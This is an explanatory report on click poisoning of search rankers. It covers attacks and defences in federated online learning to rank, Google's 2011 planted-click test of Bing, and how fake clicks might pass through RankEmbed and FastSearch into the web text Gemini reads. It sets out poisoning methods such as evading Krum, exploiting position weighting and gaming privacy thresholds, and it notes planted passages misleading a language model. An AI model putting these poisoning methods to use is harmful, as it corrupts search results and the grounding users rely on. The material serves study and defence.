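| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest values, here two of each, and average the rest | 0.50 |
| Median | Take the middle value | 0.50 |

Krum scores each model by adding up its distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and m the number of attackers. It measures distance across all the weights at once, whereas the trimmed mean and the median treat each weight separately.

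Krum generally helped against poisoned clicks once attackers made up at least 20% of participants. It did not help on MQ2007 with informational users, or on MSLR-WEB10K with informational users and 40% attackers. With only 10% attackers, it usually lowered ranking quality overall.

Multi-Krum did slightly better than Krum with navigational users and worse with informational ones, whose updates vary more. The trimmed mean and the median generally helped less than Krum, except on MQ2007, and gave little protection when there were many attackers and the users were informational. With 10% attackers and navigational users, the median made the ranker trained on MSLR-WEB10K worse.

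These rules can also reduce ranking quality when nobody attacks. Krum discards the updates from nine out of ten participants, so it loses the benefit of averaging, which reduces random error by a factor of about three (√10) for ten equally noisy updates. In the tests without attackers, Krum and the median both produced worse rankings than plain averaging. Wang and Zuccon's summary instead names Krum and the trimmed mean as the rules that reduce ranking quality, so the effect of the trimmed mean is unclear. They suggest turning such defences on only once an attack is under way, if the operator can reliably detect one.

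The operator would also need to know how many attackers there are. In the attack tests, the researchers gave the true number to the trimmed mean and both versions of Krum. If an operator sets this number to zero, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum become plain averaging.

### Updates designed to get past the defence

Wang and Zuccon conclude that poisoned updates are more effective than poisoned clicks, but this was true of only one of the two update attacks they tested.

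The weaker attack, Little Is Enough, makes malicious updates look normal. The attackers first train their own copies of the ranker honestly, then calculate each weight's average and standard deviation across those copies. If a weight averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, they might all send 0.40, which an honest participant could easily have sent. These small shifts did less harm than poisoned clicks in every setting but one, even when no defence was used.

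The stronger attack, Fang's, is designed for the rule the server uses. Against Krum, the attackers move the current shared ranker in the opposite direction to honest learning, as far as they can while Krum still selects it. If Krum selects their model, it becomes the shared ranker for everyone. With four attackers among ten participants, Krum counts only the four nearest neighbours of each model. Three of these can be accomplices sending the same model, so each attacker's model needs to be close to only one honest participant's model.

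To attack the trimmed mean, the attackers send values just outside the honest range, on the side that slows learning. Even if the server drops these values, it also drops the same number of honest values from the other side, which shifts the average towards the attackers' side. The shift is limited, which may be why Fang's attack harmed the trimmed mean and the median less than Krum and Multi-Krum.

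Someone who poisons clicks can't control the model update precisely, because normal training on the false clicks determines it. The resulting model may well be far from the honest participants' models, in which case Krum will reject it.

In the main comparison with poisoned clicks, Fang's attackers could see every honest participant's update, which is unrealistic. Attackers who knew only their own data did less damage than those with full visibility when they made up 10% or 20% of participants, but the difference shrank at 30% and 40%.

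### Removing a participant's influence

An operator who identifies an attacker can exclude it, but the shared ranker still contains what it contributed. Training again from scratch would remove this, but is slow and requires new searches from users. Wang, Liu and Zuccon (2024), in *How to Forget Clients in Federated Online Learning to Rank?*, adapted a shortcut called FedEraser. The honest participants store some of their old updates, then start again from a blank ranker and take fewer training steps. Each new update keeps its own direction but takes the length of the stored one:

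corrected update = length of old update × direction of new update

In the test, one participant in ten sent its model reversed and doubled. When the system stored every tenth update and ran three training steps per round instead of five, removing that participant's influence took about a seventeenth of the steps needed for full retraining. On MSLR-WEB10K with perfect users, nDCG@10 was 0.432 after removal and 0.439 after full retraining. With informational users, it was 0.412 after removal and 0.436 after full retraining. A version that used a hundredth of the steps reached only 0.332 with informational users.

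Tao and colleagues compared five methods and found that the simplest worked best against poisoning. In this method, the server excludes the attackers and continues training with everyone else. Honest clicks can correct a generally bad ranking because it affects ordinary searches. A backdoor, however, stays hidden during clean training because the trigger is absent, which is why further training on clean data did almost nothing to remove the backdoor from the retriever in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

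All of these tests told the system which participants to remove. In practice, identifying them may be the harder part.

### Training without a server

Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, removed the server as well. In their simulation, 100 users send their models directly to seven others chosen at random after each search, and 20 of the users are malicious. The table shows the honest users' average nDCG@10 after 300 searches each, on the dataset WEB30K with perfect users:

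| Defence | Poisoned clicks | Little Is Enough | Reversed learning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

Users who trained alone reached 0.326, so sharing models without a defence was far worse than not sharing them. Poisoned clicks did the most damage when there was no defence, and the trimmed mean largely stopped them. However, the Little Is Enough attack was more harmful with the trimmed mean than with no defence. The advantage of poisoned updates therefore depends heavily on how the system combines updates.

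Here, attackers making up 20% of users were enough to ruin the ranker, even though honest users' clicks were perfect. One possible reason is that no server resets the attackers to a shared model each round, so their models can drift further from the honest ones.

RankGuard, the researchers' own defence, tests each incoming model on the user's past clicks. For each past search, it measures how much better the new model explains the clicks than the current one does. It then calculates

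t = √(number of searches) × average improvement / standard deviation

and gives the new model a share of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ᵗ) in the updated ranker. With 100 past searches, an average improvement of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 1 and the new model gets a share of 98%. If it is worse by the same amount, it gets 2%.

RankGuard relies on a search history that attackers can't see. An attacker who knew the victim's whole history held nDCG@10 to 0.28 after 17,500 searches across the network. Testing each model on a random fifth of the history raised nDCG@10 to over 0.4, but this only worked once users had about 80 to 150 past searches. Noisy clicks are also a problem. With informational users on the Istella data, RankGuard scored 0.303 against poisoned clicks, while the best statistical defence scored 0.429.

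### Could an attacker promote one document?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a targeted attack on federated online learning to rank. The click attacks on ranked lists that have proved bounds on how much manipulation they need can promote a chosen item, but only in a ranker run by one operator. *Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Bamrara, 2021) also steers a non-federated ranker towards an attacker's goal, in this case one that tries out variations of its weights and moves towards those that get more clicks.

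Tao and colleagues consider backdoors difficult in this setting because user feedback changes too much for a trigger to stay effective. The rankers tested so far are also poor targets for word triggers. They take numerical features as input, such as a keyword-matching score, so a token like "cf" has no weight of its own for an attacker to raise. That would change if participants jointly trained a language model as the ranker, which Wang's thesis suggests as future work.

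A targeted attack might also be harder to detect than one that damages rankings generally. RankGuard checks a model only against searches the user has already made, so a model that misranks results for one new query could pass.

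## Google's 2011 test of Bing with planted clicks

Most evidence on click poisoning comes from simulations, or from fraud cases that don't measure how far a product moved in the rankings. Google accidentally produced a before-and-after measurement on a live search engine. In December 2010, about 20 Google engineers searched Google for nonsense words and clicked on unrelated pages that Google had put at the top of the results. Within two weeks, Microsoft's Bing was showing some of those pages for the same words. On 1 February 2011, Google publicly accused Microsoft of copying its results.

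### Why Google suspected Bing

When users misspelled "tarsorrhaphy", a rare eyelid operation, Google corrected the spelling and ranked a Wikipedia page about the operation first. CDRinfo's *Google Accuses Microsoft's Bing For Stealing Google's Search Results*, which summarises Google's blog post, says that Bing at first returned no results for one such misspelling. Later in the summer of 2010, Bing returned Google's top result without correcting the spelling. This seemed odd to Google, because a search engine that knew the right spelling should also have found several other pages about the operation.

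In October, Google noticed that Bing's first result and top ten results matched its own more often across a wide range of queries, according to Search Engine Land's *Google*, which broke the story. Microsoft attributed this to a new ranking algorithm it had introduced that month. The increase could have come from the new algorithm or from Bing's use of Google's results, so it is weak evidence of how much Bing relied on Google for common queries.

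### A hundred nonsense queries

Google wrote code that let it choose the top result for a query by hand. It then made up about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type, and for which Google and Bing both returned nothing or only a few poor matches. For each query, it put a real but unrelated page on top. *Google catches Bing in a sting* (Weintraub, 2011) reports that the query "hiybbprqag", for example, led to a seating chart for the Wiltern, a theatre in Los Angeles.

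The engineers took home laptops with a fresh copy of Windows and Internet Explorer 8. Google had installed the Bing toolbar and turned on Suggested Sites, a feature that recommends websites based on the one a user is viewing. From 17 December, the engineers ran the queries on Google and clicked the planted results. By 31 December, some of the pages had appeared in Bing. Google found 7 to 9 of them there, depending on when it checked, which is an attack success rate of 7% to 9%. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, could still see the "hiybbprqag" result on Bing a month later.

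Chance can't plausibly explain even seven such matches. But the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the clicks from the effect of Google's list of results, because Google doesn't seem to have planted any pages that nobody clicked. If such pages had also appeared in Bing, Microsoft would probably have been reading Google's results directly. Clicks are the likelier explanation, since Microsoft acknowledged using data from people's browsing.

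### How a click on Google reached Bing

Suggested Sites and the toolbar sent Microsoft the addresses of pages that users visited. The address of a search page usually contains the query, and the next address shows where the user went. Search Engine Land's *Bing*, a follow-up based on interviews with Microsoft, says that Bing treated that next page as a possible answer to the query. Bing did this for searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and combined the data into one signal.

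As far as Google knew, only its own results page connected "hiybbprqag" with the seating chart, so ordinary keyword matching couldn't have found the chart. The clicks must have added it to Bing's candidate set as well as affecting its rank. A corrupted reranker can't add candidates. Microsoft didn't describe the stages of its system, but Yusuf Mehdi, a senior vice president, wrote in Bing's *Setting the record straight* that browsing data helped Bing decide whether a site might belong in its index. Using clicks this way exposes a search engine's first stage to false clicks too.

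If Bing paired each query with the next page the user visited, an attacker might have been able to promote any page without Google's special code, by searching for a word and then typing in the page's address.

### Copying or learning from users

Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithm, called some of Bing's results "a cheap imitation". He argued that, however one defines copying, the planted results came directly from Google (Chapman, 2011, *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat*).

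Microsoft denied copying anyone. Harry Shum, the vice president in charge of Bing, wrote in *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) that browsing data was a small part of the more than 1,000 signals Bing used and came from customers who had agreed to share it. He dismissed the test as a stunt to create "extreme outliers in tail query ranking", meaning highly unusual results for rare queries. Microsoft also regarded learning from users as normal practice. Court records later showed that Google's ranking uses clicks too.

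The two companies' accounts are easier to reconcile than either suggested. Microsoft learned from users, but Google chose which results those users saw and in what order. Because position influences clicks, clicks on Google partly reflect Google's ranking. In the test, they reflected only that ranking, because the engineers clicked whatever Google had put on top.

Mehdi went further and likened the test to click fraud. The comparison describes the method fairly, since the clicks reflected no real preference and made Bing show irrelevant pages. But nobody was trying to make money from the planted pages, and the clicks took place on Google's own site.

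The companies also disagreed about whether Microsoft had targeted Google. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Matt Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team, pointed to a Microsoft paper, *Learning Phrase-Based Spelling Error Models from Clickthrough Data*. The paper describes how search engines' URLs show that a user has accepted a spelling suggestion, and reports collecting about 3 million corrections from three months of browser logs. Cutts thought some of the codes in those URLs were Google's. This method might explain the eyelid query, but the paper doesn't prove that Bing used it in its live rankings.

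A reader commenting on Cutts's post suggested a useful control, which nobody seems to have tried. Google could have put a made-up word on an ordinary web page, linked from there to an unrelated site and clicked the link. If Bing had then returned the site for that word, that would have shown that Bing was learning from browsing in general.

Rivals may now get some of this data openly. In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to share search and click data with qualified competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. False clicks on Google could then mislead other search engines too, unless someone filters them out first.

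### How much did the clicks weigh?

Critics objected that results for nonsense words don't show what happens in normal searches. Cutts replied that Google had used rare queries because they were the easiest to test, and that it believed Bing was doing the same for many other queries. He asked Microsoft to say how much weight the clicks had, and quoted the statistician Nate Silver's point that one signal of 1,000 could matter as much as the other 999 combined.

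A made-up ranker shows why the test can't settle this. Suppose that it scores each page for a query as

score = other signals + 5 × share of toolbar clicks

where the other signals, such as matching words and links, add up to between 0 and 95 points. The last term is the page's share of all clicks that toolbar users made after typing that query. An attacker now sends 20 false clicks to one page, and all honest clicks have gone to its best rival:

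| Query | Honest clicks | Rival's score, before and after | Attacker's page, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 0 | No rival | 0 → 5 |
| Rare query | 5 | 15 → 11 | 9 → 13 |
| Common query | 9,980 | 85 → 84.99 | 79 → 79.01 |

The same 20 clicks put the attacker's page first for the nonsense word and the rare query, but have almost no effect on the ranking for the common query. These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how Bing's real formula works.

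For the nonsense word, the attacker's page would come first whether the weight was 0.05, 5 or 50, because no other page competes with it. Google's test was like this case, the first row of the table. It showed that the weight was above zero for at least some queries, but not how large it was. For the common query, the result depends on the size of the weight. With a weight of 5, a theatre seating chart that scores 0 on the other signals could never come first, however many clicks it got. With a weight of 100, it would come first if it got more than 90% of the clicks.

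Cutts also argued that if the clicks mattered so little, Microsoft could stop using them. Stefan Weitz, Bing's director, told Search Engine Land that it made no sense to exclude so much traffic unless the traffic made results worse. His refusal doesn't prove that Bing gave the clicks much weight, because a signal that hardly affects common queries may still be worth keeping if it helps with rare ones.

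### Why rare queries are the most exposed

Common queries are harder to manipulate with false clicks for two reasons. Many pages match the words and have links from elsewhere, so the ranker has other evidence to use. Shum told Search Engine Land that Bing had many signals for common queries, fewer for rare ones and none for Google's nonsense words. Common queries also get more honest clicks, which dilute the false ones. In the made-up ranker, the attacker's page is one point behind its rival on the other signals for both the rare and the common query, but it needs 8 false clicks to rank first for the rare query and almost 15,000 for the common one.

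Real search engines seem to need clicks most when a query is new. In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, Liu, McAfee and colleagues (2017) used browsing logs to follow queries that were new to two major search engines. Some of these queries collected 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year, and their rankings improved significantly over that time. An attacker could exploit this by clicking on results for a new query before honest users do.

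Smaller search engines have more such gaps. In the US antitrust case against Google, the plaintiffs' expert looked at phrases that Google had received only one to four times and found that Bing had never received 99.8% of them, according to the plaintiffs' filing *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*. This suggests that a smaller engine has more reason to use clicks from elsewhere and fewer genuine clicks of its own to check them against.

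A single rare query reaches few people, which limits what an attacker gains from it. But rare queries together make up much of a search engine's traffic. The Slashdot post *Microsoft Lost Search War By Ignoring the Long Tail* by Art3x quotes Mehdi as saying that a third of Bing's queries were new to it. An attacker would have to guess the wording in advance, which is easier for a misspelled brand name or a new product than for most searches. Language models that write their own queries could also produce wordings with no click history, but those might be just as hard to guess.

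A search engine usually has more evidence for ranking results for a real rare query than Bing had for "hiybbprqag". Sullivan searched both engines for Pontneddfechan, a small village in Wales, and only four of Bing's top ten results matched Google's. One search proves little, but it suggests that clicks on Google didn't always determine Bing's results for unusual queries.

### Why more than 90 queries failed

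Google told Sullivan that it didn't know why most of the planted pages never appeared. Microsoft said that even when clicks on Google were the only signal, the algorithm's confidence in those clicks might be too low for it to use them. Sullivan concluded that the signal was weak because it worked only about 9% of the time, even with no competition.

That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because a search engine can require a lot of evidence before it uses a signal and still give the signal a large weight afterwards. Suppose Bing ignored a query-page pair until it had seen 25 clicks. If each of the 20 engineers had clicked each result once, every query would have had too few clicks. If a few engineers had repeated some searches, only those queries would have reached the threshold, and twice as many engineers might have gotten nearly all of them there. Google doesn't seem to have published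 the number of clicks per query, so this can't be checked.

Other possible explanations are that Microsoft used only a sample of the browsing data or that some pages needed more than two weeks to appear. A fraud filter might also have removed some of the clicks, since 20 newly installed computers all searching for the same gibberish look suspicious. Without knowing which explanation was right, an attacker couldn't tell whether to send more clicks, wait longer or disguise the clicks better.

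The test was also much smaller than a serious attack. Google made no known attempt to keep the pages ranked despite countermeasures, or to displace good results that already had genuine clicks. A click farm could supply far more than 20 people and keep them clicking for months. This would probably get more pages past a simple minimum-click threshold, but would also leave Microsoft with far more evidence of fraud.

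## Click data in Google's ranking and in the grounding of Gemini

Google also learns from clicks, and the US antitrust case against it has made part of its system public. According to the court record, clicks on Google can affect the web text that Gemini, Google's family of language models, receives before answering. The record doesn't show that anyone has exploited this with fake clicks.

Most of the detail comes from two documents. The first, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), is a four-page exhibit with notes of a call in which Nayak explained Google's ranking to James Allan, Google's expert witness. The notes aren't sworn testimony, and Google had a reason to stress how little data a rival would need to imitate its ranking, because it was fighting a proposal to make it share that data. The second is the US District Court for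 the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the September 2025 remedies ruling.

### Navboost, a table of past clicks

Navboost measures how often users click each document for each query. According to the notes, it is a lookup table that covers the most recent 13 months. According to Nayak's testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Google first uses its index to find tens of thousands of pages that match the query. Navboost and other signals reduce these to several hundred, which machine-learning models then rescore. One of those models, RankBrain, takes so much computing power that Google runs it on only the top 20 or 30 pages.

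Navboost can therefore promote only pages that Google has already retrieved. In the 2011 Bing test, false clicks seem to have brought in pages that had nothing in common with the query. The same clicks would probably achieve nothing through Navboost. Google does use user data earlier, to help decide which sites to crawl and how often, according to passages of the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025).

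Google keeps separate Navboost data for different places, and for phones and desktop computers. According to a 2014 Google newsletter presented at the trial, desktop users who searched for "Norton Pub" wanted a publishing company, while phone users wanted a pub. Because the data is separate, a click farm in one country may have no effect on results in another. But if a query gets 10,000 clicks spread evenly over 50 regions and two types of device, each combination of region and device gets only 100. An attacker who can imitate phones in one region then has to compete with 100 honest clicks instead of 10,000.

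The notes also describe Google's main ranking signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of simpler signals. The notes don't specify how Navboost's click counts enter the formula, but if the counts enter as logarithms, each tenfold increase in clicks adds the same amount to a page's score. Raising a page from 10 clicks to 100 would then take 90 fake clicks, while the same gain for a page with 10,000 clicks would take 90,000. This would be another reason rare queries are easier to manipulate than common ones.

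### RankEmbed, a model trained on clicks

RankEmbed is a dual encoder. According to the notes, it is extremely fast and good at common queries. Google later added BERT to it and called the result RankEmbedBERT.

The notes and the court's ruling describe the model differently:

| | Notes of the call, January 2025 | Court's ruling, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Search data used in training | A sample from a single month | A redacted percentage of 70 days of search logs |
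| Scores from human raters | Not mentioned | Used as well |
| Rare queries | Can perform poorly | Particularly helped |

Both descriptions may be accurate. The court ruling's 70-day figure comes from 2023 testimony, and according to the Department of Justice's exhibit, Google has been using less and less data for its machine-learning models. The training period may have shrunk in between. A model can also improve Google's answers to rare queries and still handle them worse than common ones. The praise in the ruling comes from testimony about RankEmbedBERT, whereas the notes mention only RankEmbed.

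Nayak testified that Google trains RankEmbedBERT on clicks and queries first and then fine-tunes it on human raters' scores. The fine-tuning could undo some of the harm from false clicks, but raters can judge only a tiny share of all possible queries, so a false preference on an obscure subject may remain.

Sampling also affects small attacks. The court found that Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models. The exact sampling rate is secret, but suppose Google keeps one search in 100. If an attacker makes 20 false clicks, there is an 82% chance that none of them enters the training data. A large attack would also lose 99% of its clicks, but so would honest users, so the ratio of false to honest clicks would stay about the same.

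### From RankEmbed to Gemini

When Gemini needs current facts, Google can search the web and give the model text from the results. Google calls this grounding, and RAG is one way of doing it. The search system used for this is FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search but retrieves fewer documents, and their quality is lower. The court describes FastSearch as based on RankEmbed signals. Another passage of the ruling, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case*, describes it as "derived primarily from the RankEmbed model".

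The documented path therefore has four steps:

1. Users click results on Google.
2. Google trains RankEmbed on a sample of those clicks.
3. FastSearch uses RankEmbed to select web pages.
4. Gemini reads text from those pages and writes an answer.

Navboost isn't on this list because neither document says whether FastSearch uses it. So fake clicks could distort Navboost and ordinary Google results without affecting what Gemini reads.

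The path also mostly bypasses Gemini's own training. Google doesn't use clicks to pre-train its base Gemini models. It considered doing so but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. It does use some "Search data" to train a model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was.

Other companies' products can also depend on FastSearch, because Google sells grounding through Vertex AI, part of its cloud business. Customers receive information from the FastSearch results but not the ranked results themselves, so they probably can't easily check the order with their own reranker. The Gemini app gets additional help, including access to parts of Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Clicks play little part in building that database, so it could give Gemini facts that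 fake clicks barely affect.

### One model for both stages

RankEmbed is used in both stages of a search pipeline, retrieval and ranking. As a dual encoder, it works like a retriever, and Nayak testified that it adds "a few more documents" to those found through the index. Its scores also help to rank the documents.

In ordinary Google Search, fake clicks that taught RankEmbed to favour a page could bring it into the candidate set and then raise its position there. But the page would still have to compete on more than 100 other signals, including its links and the quality of its site.

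FastSearch may have fewer safeguards. If RankEmbed alone chose and ordered the pages, the usual two conditions for reaching the language model would become one:

RankEmbed rank ≤ m

where m is the number of pages passed to the model. No separate reranker would get the chance to reject a bad page. The word "primarily" in the ruling suggests that FastSearch uses other signals too, but the public record doesn't list them. Ryan Jones, a search marketer quoted by Search Engine Journal, suspects that FastSearch skips some of Google's spam and quality checks. This is plausible for a system built for speed, but it is only a guess.

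### How far a false click can spread

In a lookup table, a false click changes the entry for the query the attacker searched. Suppose an attacker searches for "how long do fleas live" many times and always clicks an advertisement for flea powder. The advertisement gains clicks for that query, but the entry for "flea lifespan" stays the same. According to the notes, Google uses Navboost in both directions, from queries to documents and back, but they don't explain what the reverse lookup is for. False clicks on one query could therefore have some effect on others.

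A trained model is different because similar queries have similar vectors. Let the advertisement's vector be (1, 1), and suppose that training on the false clicks moves it to (2, 1.5):

| Query | Query vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do fleas live | (2, 1) | 3 | 5.5 |
| Flea lifespan | (1.8, 1.2) | 3 | 5.4 |
| When will my tax refund arrive | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The advertisement's score for "flea lifespan" rises almost as much, even though the attacker never searched for it. A good article with vector (2.5, 0) scores 5 and 4.5 for the two flea queries, so the advertisement now outranks it on both. The tax query is unaffected because its vector points in an unrelated direction.

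The spread can also work against the attacker. RankEmbed computes each document's vector from its text, so the same training would probably raise other advertisements for flea powder, including competitors'. Honest clicks spread as well. In Navboost's table, the attacker has to outweigh only the honest clicks on one query, whereas in RankEmbed, honest clicks on every question about the lifespan of fleas counteract the fake ones. If 50 people search for the exact wording and 5,000 search for something similar, the attacker may need far more clicks to mislead the model than to distort the table. An attack on RankEmbed is therefore likely to affect more queries than one on Navboost, but to require more fake clicks.

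A false click leaves Navboost after 13 months (18 months before 2017), while RankEmbed would keep what it had learned from the click at least until Google trained it again. Retraining from scratch on the latest 70 days of searches would remove the effect of an old attack, but some of the effect might survive if Google continued from the existing weights.

### Why Google doesn't simply predict clicks

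According to the exhibit, Google avoids the simpler approach of ranking results with a model trained to predict which ones users will click, because clicks are "easily manipulated" and are a poor guide to whether a change improves users' experience.

Nayak testified that Google does train all three of its main deep-learning models for ranking partly on click and query data. The aim seems to be to keep clicks from deciding the ranking alone. He also said it would be risky to leave the whole ranking to deep learning, because the result would be very hard to control.

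Google had about 16,000 human raters at the time of the trial. Engineers test proposed changes on sets of perhaps 15,000 queries with rated results. These tests should catch a poisoned model that ranks worse overall, but they are much less likely to catch one that promotes a single page for a few unusual queries, since the test set may contain none of those queries.

Much less is known about how Google removes fake clicks before it trains on the rest. The documents from the case don't describe a filter. The closest statement is in a January 2026 affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). In it, Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, objected to disclosing scores that identify spam pages, writing that fighting spam "depends on obscurity". Google may keep its click filters secret for the same reason, but then outsiders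 can't judge how well they work.

### When correcting for position magnifies fake clicks

Google also has to correct for position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, set out the theory behind the common remedy, which gives each click the weight

1 / examination probability of its position

Suppose that 1,000 people search, 90% of them look at first place and 10% look at tenth. Both results are good enough that everyone who looks at one clicks it. The first gets 900 clicks and the tenth gets 100. After weighting, both get the same total:

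900 / 0.9 = 1,000 and 100 / 0.1 = 1,000

This correction removes the advantage of first place, but it also magnifies fake clicks. A bot programmed to click the tenth result always finds it, so the real examination probability is 1, but the ranker still divides by 0.1. One fake click in tenth place therefore counts as 10 instead of 1, as much as nine genuine clicks in first place (9 / 0.9).

The advantage is greatest at the start of an attack. Once the page reaches first place, each new fake click counts as only 1.1. Honest clicks on the tenth result get the same tenfold weight, so fake clicks have no advantage over them.

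The method learns only from clicks and doesn't treat a missing click as evidence that a result is bad, which helps the defender. Fake visitors who see a rival's result and deliberately skip it, like those who pushed the flea collar down the ranking in the fake-shopper example, would have no direct effect on the method's estimate.

Joachims and colleagues found that the method coped well with noisy clicks in simulations and improved results on a working search engine. But random mistakes are spread over many results, whereas an attacker's clicks all favour the same one. An operator could limit the damage by capping the weight at, say, 3, so that a fake click in tenth place would count as 3 instead of 10. The cap would also cut the total for the good result in tenth place from 1,000 to 300, so some of the position bias would return.

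Google has its own correction for position. According to the exhibit, an early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it, which favoured links that were already near the top. For "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second. An engineer then developed a version that takes position into account. The public copy of the notes omits the names of both signals and gives no formula, so we can't tell whether Google weights clicks by the inverse of the examination probability, or whether its method magnifies fake clicks.

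### No known attack on Gemini through clicks

No public evidence shows that fake clicks have changed an answer from Gemini. For that to happen, enough fake clicks would have to pass Google's filters and enter the training sample to outweigh the real ones. Their effect would then have to last through fine-tuning on raters' scores. The promoted page would also have to reach FastSearch's short list, and Gemini would have to rely on it.

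The last step, getting the language model to believe a planted result, may be the easiest. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact. In the *SilentRetrieval* experiment, planted passages usually misled the language model if they reached the top five retrieved for it. That model is older and much smaller than Gemini, which may well be harder to fool.

The question would be hard to settle from outside Google. If a page rose after a burst of fake clicks, an observer couldn't tell whether Navboost, RankEmbed or something else was responsible. But researchers could test part of the path in a laboratory by training a dual encoder on a public click log such as Baidu's, adding false clicks for a few queries, and measuring how far the effect spreads to similar queries and to a language model's answers.

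### Sharing the clicks with competitors

The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) turned its ruling into a formal order on 5 December 2025, which requires Google to share with qualified competitors the user data behind RankEmbed and Glue, a larger log that includes Navboost's data. Reid confirmed in an affidavit that, as of January 2026, Glue still covered 13 months of searches. The 2026 filings and reports don't seem to describe changes to Navboost, RankEmbed or FastSearch, but Nayak had already said in the 2025 call that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up around language models.

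Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone parts of the order. Judge Amit Mehta refused in May because the data sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The government has also appealed, and both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

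The European Union went further in July 2026, when it ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that can search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The recipients get daily records for five years, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google announced an appeal in September, citing privacy concerns (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

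Any fake clicks in the shared data might do more harm at other companies than at Google. The US order doesn't require Google to share the raters' scores it uses to fine-tune RankEmbedBERT, so a competitor would need its own raters to correct for fake clicks in a similar way. US competitors will also receive only a limited number of copies of the data. If Google discovers an attack after sending a copy, it can clean its own data, but the competitor may keep training on the fake clicks.

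Privacy rules could keep some of these clicks out. One common method removes any query made by fewer than a set number of people. This mostly removes rare queries, which are also the easiest to manipulate. In an earlier European data release, Google's filters excluded 99% of queries, according to evidence in the US case. Rijo reports that Google has now failed in its effort to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the European data. Keeping those queries makes the data more useful to competitors but may also let more manipulated queries through.

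A click farm could also exploit the threshold. Suppose the filter requires 50 users and only five real people have made a query. If the farm added 45 fake users, the query would pass the filter, and 90% of the users behind its shared record would be fake.
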